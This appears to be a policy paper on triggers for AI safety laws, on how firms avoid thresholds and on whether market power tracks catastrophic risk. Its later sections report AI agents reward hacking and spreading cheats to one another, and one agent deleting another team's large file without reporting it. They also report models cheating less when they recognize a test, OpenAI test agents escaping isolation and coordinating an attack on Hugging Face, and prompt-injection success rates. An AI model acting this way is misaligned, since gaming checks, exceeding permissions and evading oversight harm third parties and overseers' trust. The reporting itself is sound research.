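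Avoidance can also help the largest firms. In a simulation by Alvero and colleagues, the biggest banks gained market share under Dodd–Frank, even though they faced the strictest rules, because medium-sized banks limited their growth and fewer small ones entered. A safety law could likewise increase the largest AI developers' market share if mid-sized developers stayed small to avoid it.

The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) describes how financial-technology companies get around the debit-card fee limit without any bank having to shrink. They offer their cards through partner banks, each of which has less than $10 billion in assets and can therefore charge higher fees. The total business can grow while each bank stays below the threshold.

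Studies of listed companies give a more mixed picture. Several US securities rules depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* reports that companies did not cluster below the $75 million threshold from 1993 to 2002. After the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 tightened financial controls, they clustered modestly from 2003 to 2009 and hardly at all from 2010 to 2015. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found significant clustering at several float thresholds and estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median company 4.1 percent of its market value.

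These results can be partly reconciled, because clustering below the threshold depends on the cost of avoiding the duties as well as the cost of complying with them. A company can lower its public float by buying back shares, but it may need that money for something else. If few companies cluster, compliance may be cheap or staying below the threshold may be expensive.

Clusters of firms below a threshold can also understate its effect. From 1973 to 2009, Finnish firms paid a payroll tax about 2.5 percentage points higher if their yearly capital depreciation exceeded a set amount, most recently €50,500. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) found 18 percent fewer firms above the threshold than there would otherwise have been. The shortage extended to firms at more than eight times the threshold.

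They explain this with a simple model. Suppose that 10 percent of small firms become large each year and 10 percent of large firms become small. Half of all firms will then be large in the long run. If a threshold discourages a fifth of the small firms that would have grown, only 8 percent become large each year, and the long-run share of large firms falls to

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.10) = 44 percent.

Some of the missing firms would by now be far above the threshold, so a study that looked only at firms near it would not notice them. The AI thresholds are too recent to have had such an effect, but one that stayed unchanged for decades might discourage new competitors in a way that is hard to see.

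### Facebook Marketplace and Telegram

Meta lost a gatekeeper designation by changing a service. In 2023 the European Commission designated Facebook Marketplace, partly because more than 10,000 businesses used it. Meta then removed business users, including those the Commission had counted, and limited the service to sales between consumers. In April 2025 Marketplace became the first service removed from the list of designated services, after the Commission concluded that fewer than 10,000 businesses had been active on it in 2024.

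Meta did this openly, and the number fell because the service had changed. The Digital Markets Act forbids companies from splitting up a service to get below the thresholds, but this rule does not require them to keep their business customers.

In February 2024 the messaging service Telegram declared 41 million monthly users in the EU, just under the 45 million that would put it in the Digital Services Act's strictest tier. In August it said only that it had "significantly fewer" than 45 million. The Financial Times reported that month that the Commission was checking whether Telegram had understated its audience. The right count is partly a legal question, because Telegram counts only users of features that may qualify as an online platform, and private messaging does not.

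A figure just below a threshold does not prove avoidance. OpenAI once declared a figure just below the Digital Services Act threshold for ChatGPT's search feature, and its next figure was far above it. The Act lets the European Commission rely on other evidence when it doubts a company's count.

### Loopholes in compute thresholds

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways a developer could get a more capable model without passing a compute threshold. The paper was written while President Biden's executive order was in force, so some of the gaps it describes in American law no longer exist in the same form. All four techniques have ordinary engineering uses, so a developer that uses one is not necessarily avoiding the law.

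| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning | Adds capability through compute that a law may not count | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute |
| Reusing an older model to train a new one | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Cover the new model if the older one is above the threshold, or make the threshold 10 times lower |
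| Expanding a smaller trained model | 20 to 76 percent less training compute | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations in the US and 5 × 10^24 in the EU |
| Using more compute for each answer | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more per answer | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

Fine-tuning is the simplest case. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^25. Each amount is below the US threshold, but the total, 1.2 × 10^26, is above it. The proposed rule would count both amounts because the fine-tuning is a third of the original training. It would also add up repeated rounds of fine-tuning, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by dividing the work into small steps.

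Pistillo and Villalobos derive the figure of 15 percent from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. They treat a 2 percent reduction in error as the smallest reliable sign of improvement. That reduction requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times the original compute, an increase of 14.4 percent.

One argument for counting fine-tuning only above a minimum amount was that developers had published more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone, far too many for a regulator to track. The EU and California count fine-tuning with no minimum, which leaves firms less room to avoid their thresholds. This seems manageable, because most of those versions involve little extra training and remain far below either threshold.

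Reusing an older model is harder to deal with. A developer can use a large model to train a smaller one by distillation, and sell only the smaller one. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the large model might never reach the market, in which case the rule works only if regulators also look for unreleased models. California's law partly addresses this by covering a developer that has trained a model above 10^26 operations, whether or not it releases that model. But the developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, and the smaller one may not qualify. A company that distills somebody else's large model may not be covered at all.

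A law would close both gaps if it covered every model derived from one above the threshold, as New York's originally did. The alternative, a threshold ten times lower for reused models, depends on an uncertain estimate of how much compute reuse saves. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one distilled model that was 40 percent smaller than the original and another whose developers used 50 times less compute. The two researchers acknowledge that the experiments behind such figures were not designed to measure the savings.

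Expansion starts with a small trained model and adds new parameters, which the developer then trains. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch. The EU counts the compute used for both the original training and the expansion, but the total can still be lower than for an equally capable model trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a cautious legislator could assume the largest reduction in compute and set the US threshold for expanded models at 2 × 10^25 operations.

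Pistillo and Villalobos's rule for the compute a model uses when it answers would be the hardest to apply. A model trained with 10^24 operations that used a thousand times the normal compute per answer would count as one trained with 10^26. The conversion rate is different for mathematics and coding, so the same model could be above the threshold for one task and below it for another. Customers often choose how long a model works on a problem, so they could change its legal status without the developer's knowledge. Pistillo and Villalobos do note that extra compute makes every answer more expensive, which naturally limits its use.

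Each fix makes the trigger more accurate but more complicated. If the threshold depended on how the developer built the model, a regulator would have to examine the training method, and developers would have something new to dispute. It may be better to count all training compute and let officials designate the exceptions, as the EU act does, than to write a separate rule for each technique.

### Moving revenue out of reach

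A revenue threshold gives a company a reason to put its models in one legal entity and its sales in another. Suppose one owner has a research company and a sales company. The research company trains models and licenses them to the sales company for $100 million a year, and the sales company earns $600 million a year from customers. If only the research company's revenue counted, it would be well below the $500 million threshold.

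California's SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so an owner cannot escape its revenue threshold by creating more subsidiaries, moving the sales company to another country or placing the models with a new subsidiary that has no income. Officials do not have to prove that the owner intended to avoid the threshold, which makes the rule easy to enforce.

However, the rule applies only to companies linked by control. If the sales company is independent, its $600 million does not count. The income of a wealthy investor that owns 30 percent of a laboratory and supplies its computers also does not count if the investor does not control the laboratory. Similarly, financial-technology companies and small banks do business together, but the law measures each firm separately.

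A legislature could extend the rule to partners that sell a developer's model, or count what end customers pay for it. But if a large software company resold a small laboratory's model, the laboratory would then bear the heaviest duties because of money it never received. A trigger based on research spending could reduce the problem, because the laboratory would have to pay for training no matter who sold the model. That trigger would need its own affiliate rule, or the laboratory's owner could divide the spending between several companies.

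### Whether AI developers have done this

Nobody seems to have shown that an AI developer kept a model below a compute threshold, or moved revenue to another company, to avoid safety duties. Pistillo and Villalobos describe what developers could do but report no case of one doing it.

Avoidance would also be difficult to detect. The bank studies worked because researchers knew each bank's assets and had many banks to compare. For AI models, there are few observations, and outsiders often have to estimate the compute. If an estimate were off by a factor of 2.2, the average error in Epoch AI's test-score method, a model that took 9.5 × 10^25 operations could appear to have taken either 4.3 × 10^25 or 2.1 × 10^26. Errors of that size would hide a cluster of models just below 10^26, even if several developers had deliberately stopped there.

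For now, the leading developers also have little reason to hold back to avoid a threshold. The banks that shrank were just above a threshold, while banks far above it accepted the duties because shrinking would have cost more. A leading AI developer competes by training the best model it can, and the state laws mostly require it to write documents and run tests that it may be running anyway. A company close to the threshold has more reason to hold back, and all developers would have more reason to do so if legislators added stricter duties, such as mandatory outside approval before release.

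### Escaping a finding of dominance

A developer could try to avoid dominance by giving up customers, but this would be an expensive way to save on compliance. A developer with $40 billion of sales and 52 percent of a market would have to lose about $2.3 billion of those sales to rivals to bring its share down to 49 percent. Even then, an EU authority could find it dominant.

Arguing for a wider market is a much easier way to avoid a dominance finding. In *FTC v. Meta*, adding YouTube to the market cut Meta's share by almost half without Meta losing any users. OpenAI could similarly argue that ChatGPT competes with search engines, and Anthropic that its coding agent competes with every general-purpose model. These arguments need not be abusive and may well be right, but they let a developer contest its status without changing its models or reporting false numbers.

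Product changes can strengthen such an argument, as they did when Meta's apps came to resemble TikTok. Meta had good commercial reasons for the change, and the court did not have to ask whether the lawsuit had influenced it. An AI developer that added shopping, video and search to its assistant would make the product more useful and its market harder to define.

A developer can also grow through deals that stop short of control. In *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, Vaithyanathan (2026) counts eight transactions between AI laboratories and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. Nearly all fell outside merger law. The UK authority decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had found other investors and could buy computing power elsewhere. In October 2025 Microsoft disclosed a stake of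 about 27 percent in the restructured OpenAI.

These decisions were about mergers, not dominance. They matter here because two partners' market shares are normally counted separately if neither company controls the other, even if one depends heavily on the other. Vaithyanathan reports that advisory firms increasingly describe a deal's structure as a way to manage the risk of merger review. This suggests that some companies plan around the test, but it does not show that Microsoft and OpenAI did so, and OpenAI had an obvious business reason to want more than one supplier.

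Brazilian law lets the competition authority review deals below the usual revenue thresholds. The authority used this power to review Microsoft's arrangement with the AI company Inflection because its effect resembled that of an ordinary acquisition. A safety law could give its regulator a similar power to treat closely linked companies as one. Vaithyanathan warns that a test broad enough to capture scattered influence could also capture ordinary investment.

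Finally, a developer can go to court. Whether this helps depends less on the kind of trigger than on whether the duties apply during the case. ByteDance had to obey the Digital Markets Act while it challenged its designation, so the lawsuit did not delay its duties. If a safety law suspended the duties until the last appeal was decided, even a developer with a weak case could delay them for several years.

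### Numbers and standards

Firms can plan to stay just below a numerical threshold because they know exactly where it is. Dominance is a standard that an authority applies by weighing the facts, so firms have no exact limit to stay under. A developer cannot plan to have 49 percent of a market if nobody knows whether the authority will count visits, users or sales, or which rivals it will include. A dominance test should therefore produce less clustering, although the market shares that EU law uses as guides give firms a target once an authority has defined the market.

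But the merger decisions show that firms can also plan around a standard. The UK authority says there is no bright line between influence and control, yet the companies still arranged partnerships that fell short of control. Firms with the best lawyers are quickest to learn from each decision what authorities will accept.

The main difference is that a firm can stay under a numerical threshold quietly, before any official has examined it, as thousands of French employers did. To avoid a dominance finding, it must usually persuade an authority or a judge, who can demand its internal documents and hear from its rivals. A standard like dominance is therefore harder to evade in secret, but it is also easier to contest and slower to settle, and for AI the delay may be the greater weakness.

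### When avoidance is what the law wants

Avoidance is not always a failure of the law. The Digital Markets Act protects businesses that depend on a platform to reach their customers, and Marketplace no longer had many such businesses after Meta's changes. The sellers that Meta removed lost an outlet, but there was also less reason to regulate the service. Similarly, a chatbot that withdrew from the EU would no longer expose Europeans to the harms that the Digital Services Act is meant to reduce.

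When a developer avoids a safety law's duties, the public benefits only if the developer does something safer instead. Training a smaller, less capable model to stay below a compute threshold would give the public some of the protection the law was meant to provide, but reaching the same capability by a method the law did not count would give it none. Withdrawing a model from one country would also do little to reduce catastrophic risk there, because a weapon or cyberattack built with the model elsewhere could still harm that country.

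Of the ways to avoid a threshold, avoiding dominance has the weakest connection with safety. A developer that lost customers to rivals until it was no longer dominant would make the market more competitive, which is the aim of competition law, but its most dangerous model would be as capable as before.

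## Whether market power goes with catastrophic risk

A dominance trigger would put the extra safety duties on the AI developers with the most market power. This makes sense only if those developers are also the most likely to cause a catastrophe. There are good theoretical arguments for and against that, and the direct evidence covers only about ten companies.

### How market power could raise the risk

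The simplest link is that a developer that can charge well above its costs has more money to spend on chips and researchers, so it can train more capable models, which can do more damage. But money also comes from investors and from other businesses. Google has less than 30 percent of every worldwide AI market with usable figures, yet its models are close to the best. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of capabilities in October, and that Google was closer to the lead than at any time since February.

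Market power can also come with wide deployment. If most banks and hospitals run on one developer's model, a single fault can affect them all at once. Suppose every developer's model has an independent 1 percent chance each year of a serious fault. If one developer serves everybody, there is a 1 percent chance that the fault reaches everybody. If four developers each serve a quarter of customers, that chance falls to one in 100 million. But the chance that at least one of the four models has a fault is

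1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9 percent.

Concentration therefore raises the risk of catastrophe when the danger is that systems all fail together, and lowers it when one bad model is enough to cause the harm. The state laws mainly address the second kind of danger, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

Widespread failure does not require dominance either. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, which had well under 40 percent of the market for its kind of security software, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and closing clinics. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

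AI agents may also pass faults to one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. These results show that faults can spread between connected agents. They do not show that a dominant developer makes this more likely, because the experiments did not vary any developer's market share.

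Dependence is another route from market power to catastrophic risk. Suppose a regulator discovers that users can get a model to help with a cyberattack. Withdrawing the model would be easy if a few thousand people used it, but very hard if hospitals needed it to schedule operations. A developer that expects the regulator to hesitate has less reason to be careful, much as a bank may take more risks if it expects a government rescue. This route fits a dominance test best, because in both cases an authority looks at whether customers could go elsewhere. Many currently could, since about half of the American businesses in Ramp's data that buy AI pay both OpenAI and Anthropic.

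Finally, a powerful developer might weaken the rules or their enforcement. In August 2025, a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that campaigns against strict state AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The AI industry can clearly apply political pressure, but this seems to depend more on wealth than on a position in any particular market, since a16z is an investor with no AI model of its own to sell.

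### How it could lower the risk or make no difference

A profitable developer has more to lose from a disaster. Suppose that skipping a month of tests would earn a developer an extra $200 million but add 1 percentage point to the chance of an accident that destroys the company. If the company's future profits are worth $10 billion, the added risk costs it $100 million, so it skips the tests. If they are worth $50 billion, the risk costs $500 million and it runs them. In general, caution pays when

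p × V > G,

where p is the added chance of ruin, V the value of the company's future and G the gain from hurrying. Market power raises V.

A dominant developer may be more careful than a struggling one and still not nearly careful enough, because a company can lose only what it is worth, while a catastrophe might cost everybody else far more. If the accident would do $1 trillion of damage, a 1-percentage-point risk has an expected cost to society of $10 billion, 20 times the $500 million it costs the $50 billion company.

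Challengers may cut corners to catch up. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) accepts that customers and the fear of regulation give developers some commercial reason to be safe, but argues that fierce competition distorts these incentives. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher's warning that even if one laboratory wants to act responsibly, others can cut corners, which "pushes all to speed up".

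The best-known complaint, however, was about the market leader. When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products". ChatGPT had far more users than any other assistant at the time. OpenAI may have felt that rivals were close behind, but its lead had evidently not removed the pressure to put products first.

Rivals could ease the pressure by cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025, and developers could also share reports of accidents or agree to pause when a model fails a safety test. Felstead points out that a joint pause looks like an agreement to restrict output, which is highly suspect under American antitrust law. A single dominant developer could pause without an agreement, an advantage of market power that is not usually considered in competition law.

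Some dangers don't depend on a developer's sales. Anyone can download an open-weight model from a developer with hardly any customers. A model can also do damage while its developer is still testing it.

### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition might affect caution. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

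A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Consider the version in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, compared with letting another team win, is worth s × e to it. Against this gain of εse/μ, the team must set the extra risk of disaster if it was going to win anyway, which is ε/n. The two are equal when

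s = μ / (en),

and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams or more enmity means less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because ability then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

The paper also solves the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Its formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

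| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five makes a disaster much more likely in every row, which seems to support having a concentrated industry. But when teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, it falls from 3.0 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. In that version only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

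In a model of an AI race where every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to complete safety, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. If market power reflected a large technical lead, a dominant developer would therefore be fairly safe. But a company can keep its customers through habit and distribution even when a rival matches its technology.

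The paper does not consider regulation, but under its rules a dominance trigger could increase the risk of disaster. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1, everyone knows this, and e = 1. Without a law, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3, its lead over the second team, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Now suppose a law makes only the leader choose complete safety. Its score falls to 0.5, which leaves the race between the other two. The second team leads the third by 0.1, so it wins with a safety of 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent. If the law applied to all three teams, the leader would win and the risk would be zero.

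This result depends on the duties being heavy enough to make the leader lose the race, and today's reporting duties are not. The model also assumes one race, one winner and no harm from the losers, whereas real developers release AI models every few weeks and several may be dangerous at once. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that a team may need some kinds of safety for its system to work at all. If so, those precautions would help the team win. Armstrong and colleagues show that fewer competitors can mean more caution under stated assumptions, but they have no data on whether AI developers meet those assumptions.

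### The same dispute about banks

Economists have argued for decades over whether competition makes banks safer, and they have had thousands of banks to study. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) set out the case against competition, which is the p × V argument applied to banks. A bank protected from competition has a valuable license to earn future profits, which it loses if it fails. Competition makes that license less valuable, so the bank has less to lose. Since insured depositors do not demand higher interest from a reckless bank, it then has a strong incentive to gamble.

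Keeley tested whether market power was related to risk at large American bank holding companies in the 1970s and 1980s, when states were removing limits on competition. Banks with more market power, measured by their market value relative to the book value of their assets, held more capital. They also paid less to borrow through large uninsured deposits, a sign that lenders thought them less likely to fail.

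Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, answered that Keeley had left out the borrowers. Suppose a firm borrows $100. It can choose a safe project that returns $125, or a gamble that returns $127 nine times in ten and otherwise nothing, leaving the firm bankrupt and unable to repay. A bank with competitors charges 5 percent interest. The firm would keep $20 from the safe project and an average of $19.80 from the gamble, so it chooses the safe project. If a monopoly bank charges 20 percent, the firm would keep $5 from the safe project and an average of $6.30 from the gamble, so it gambles. The bank expects to collect 0.9 × $120 = $108, more than the $105 it would have received at the lower rate, so it accepts the risk of default.

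The data support both sides. Boyd, De Nicoló and Jalal examined about 2,500 small American banks and a second sample from 134 other countries, and found that banks in more concentrated markets were closer to failure. But Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2006) found that, across 69 countries from 1980 to 1997, crises were less common where a few banks held most of the assets. Crises were also less common where the law restricted competition less, which suggests that concentration and weak competition are different things. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017) used the staggered removal of barriers to banking between American states, which comes closer to an experiment, and found that more competition made banks riskier.

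Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) showed how both mechanisms can operate together. Lower interest rates make borrowers less likely to default, but they also reduce the income from borrowers who repay, which banks use to absorb losses. In their model, adding competitors to a very concentrated market can make banks safer at first and then riskier.

The banking literature does not support a simple rule that dominant firms are riskier or safer. Keeley's mechanism carries over to AI fairly well, since a developer with a valuable business would not want to lose it. Boyd and De Nicoló's carries over less directly, but the risk-taking could still come from customers. If a dominant developer charged more for a well-guarded model, some customers might switch to a cheap open-weight model with no effective safeguards, though nobody seems to have measured how many would.

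### Which developers' agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, lets outsiders compare developers on the same tests. In its reward-hacking test, agents do ordinary computer work in which a shortcut would either satisfy the scorer without doing the job properly or break a limit on what the agent may do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, without reporting it. The test has 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

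| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Various | Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |

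OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers most likely to count as dominant, made the seven models that cheated least. SpaceXAI, which has a small share of most markets, made one of the models that cheated most. On this measure, a dominance trigger would cover the developers whose models cheated less and miss some of the others.

But two Google models differ by 54.8 percentage points, more than OpenAI's best model and Grok 4.7 do. A company's market power can hardly explain a gap between its own products. The results therefore support assessing each model individually, whatever test the law uses to choose the developer.

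With so few developers, the pattern could also be a coincidence. If there were five developers and market power had no effect on cheating, the two with the most market power would still have the lowest rates one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two companies out of five. Testing more models from the same companies wouldn't change those odds, because the number of companies would stay the same. Even a reliable pattern wouldn't establish the cause. Profits from market power might pay for better training, or developers might gain market power because businesses buy from those whose agents they trust.

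The individual rates are also uncertain. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Some models may behave better because they recognize a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's models in a setting designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line describing the environment as part of a test of agents' behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. On peralice's wider set of tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, although the two models got the same score on Gray Swan's test. peralice calls the work very tentative. Automated checks can also miss cheating, so AISI,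 the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats the rates in its own study as lower bounds.

Developers rank differently depending on the kind of danger. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that Google did best at resisting these attacks. Attackers using 15 different attacks succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7 percent against the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 94.3 percent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. On safeguards against misuse for biological weapons, single attempts by Gray Swan's attackers succeeded 2.9 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent against Gemini 4 Neon.

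A widely used model can cheat many times even if it cheats at a low rate. A model that cheats in 0.8 percent of a billion tasks does so 8 million times, more than one that cheats in half of 10 million tasks. Most of those cases would be trivial. Catastrophic risk depends on whether a model can do something terrible even once, and an average over ordinary office tasks is weak evidence about that.

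### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skill with ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work offline and separately, but they escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. By Faisal's account, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible.

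METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two staff members from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. They found that the agents had used the bulletin board to coordinate an attack lasting several days. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, considers this investigation far more revealing than OpenAI's own report, which it faults for saying little about the company's decisions and safety culture.

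The agents attacked a third party during an internal test, and no customer was involved. The attack could have gone the same way if OpenAI had had no sales. A dominance trigger would probably have covered OpenAI because of ChatGPT, but it would not cover a new laboratory that ran the same test with equally capable agents.

Other cases also come from testing. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorized actions online during a British safety evaluation. The collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 cases from capability evaluations.

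The break-in killed nobody and caused far less harm than the state laws describe. It shows that a model can hurt outsiders before anyone buys it, but one incident is not enough to tell how often this happens or whether it happens more at large companies. OpenAI runs more agents than most developers, so it has more chances for an accident. OpenAI also let investigators in, whereas a smaller company might have had a similar accident that nobody heard about.

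### How soon open-weight models catch up

If only dominant developers could build the most dangerous models, it would matter less that a dominance test misses other developers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how long the others take to catch up. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

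The gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B when it came out in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, so it has been months long for more than two years. This measure may understate the leaders' advantage, since they could have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

Open-weight models trail closed ones by somewhat longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that Kimi, whose weights came out in November, matched Mythos, an Anthropic model from June, on three simulated networks used to test hacking. Neither model completed the hardest network.

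These abilities are useful to attackers. When a software company fixes a security flaw, the fix can reveal the flaw to anyone who reads the code before users get the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had GLM-5.3 study such fixes for the Firefox browser. The model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim.

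Moonshot AI and Z.ai hardly appear in the data on Western markets, so a dominance test would miss them. Nobody can recall their models once people have downloaded them, and users can remove the safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think open-weight models are narrowing the gap in AI ability between China and the United States. A duty that applied only to OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore control a given ability for a few months before other developers offered it with weaker safeguards or none.

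The months before open-weight models catch up with the leading ones could still be useful. If the leading developers had to test for dangerous abilities and report what they found, governments would learn what open-weight models might soon do, and could warn hospitals or fix software in time. This is a good argument for covering whichever developer reaches a new ability first. It supports a dominance test only while the dominant developers are also the most advanced, and only if the authority has already found them dominant, since a nine-month investigation would outlast the gap.

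The measured lags do not show that any current open-weight model could cause a catastrophe. An attack on a browser is serious but falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Defenders can also use the same models to find flaws before attackers do.

### Ratings of developers' safety practice

Tests of models leave out much of what a safety law covers, such as whether a company has an emergency plan or protects whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, asks outside experts to grade companies on these things. Its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba Cloud got a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of much more powerful AI.

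This order is similar to the order on Gray Swan's cheating test. The companies with the most AI customers do better than the challengers, which is consistent with profits paying for caution but not with market power making a developer careless. But Meta got a D even though its parent business is highly profitable, so profits alone are not enough to make a developer cautious.

The timing also counts against market power as the cause. Anthropic had the best grade in the first edition of the index, in December 2024, before it overtook OpenAI in sales to businesses. Its caution may have helped it win customers, or may reflect its founders' views.

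In July 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI also scored companies' methods of managing risk, giving Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33 percent, Meta 22 percent, Google DeepMind 20 percent and xAI 18 percent. Meta was ahead of Google here, though well behind it in the *AI Safety Index*. Both ratings depend heavily on what companies publish, so they may favor a company that writes good documents over one that quietly takes good precautions. Still, they suggest that a law mainly requiring developers to write and publish safety plans is most needed for developers that a dominance test would mostly leave out.

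### Harms that grow with the number of users

Market position matters more for harms that grow with the number of users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users then, so that is 1.2 million people. At the same rate, a chatbot with 10 million weekly users would have 15,000 such people. The same flaw in how the chatbots respond to these users would do about 80 times as much harm in ChatGPT, even if the two models were identical.

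Harm to minors and political persuasion also grow with the number of users. If a chatbot changed the vote of one user in a thousand, it would change 100 votes with 100,000 users and 50,000 votes with 50 million. Weapons are different, since one person with the right model might be enough to carry out an attack. Doubling a developer's users would roughly double the harm from a bad answer about self-harm, but it would not change the most damage that a single attacker could do.

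Catastrophic harms and harms that depend on a large audience overlap somewhat. Gray Swan lists harmful manipulation among the catastrophic risks, but California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves it out. A manipulation campaign that swung a national election could matter more than many physical disasters. It would also need a large audience, so user numbers would be a sensible trigger for safety duties that address this risk.

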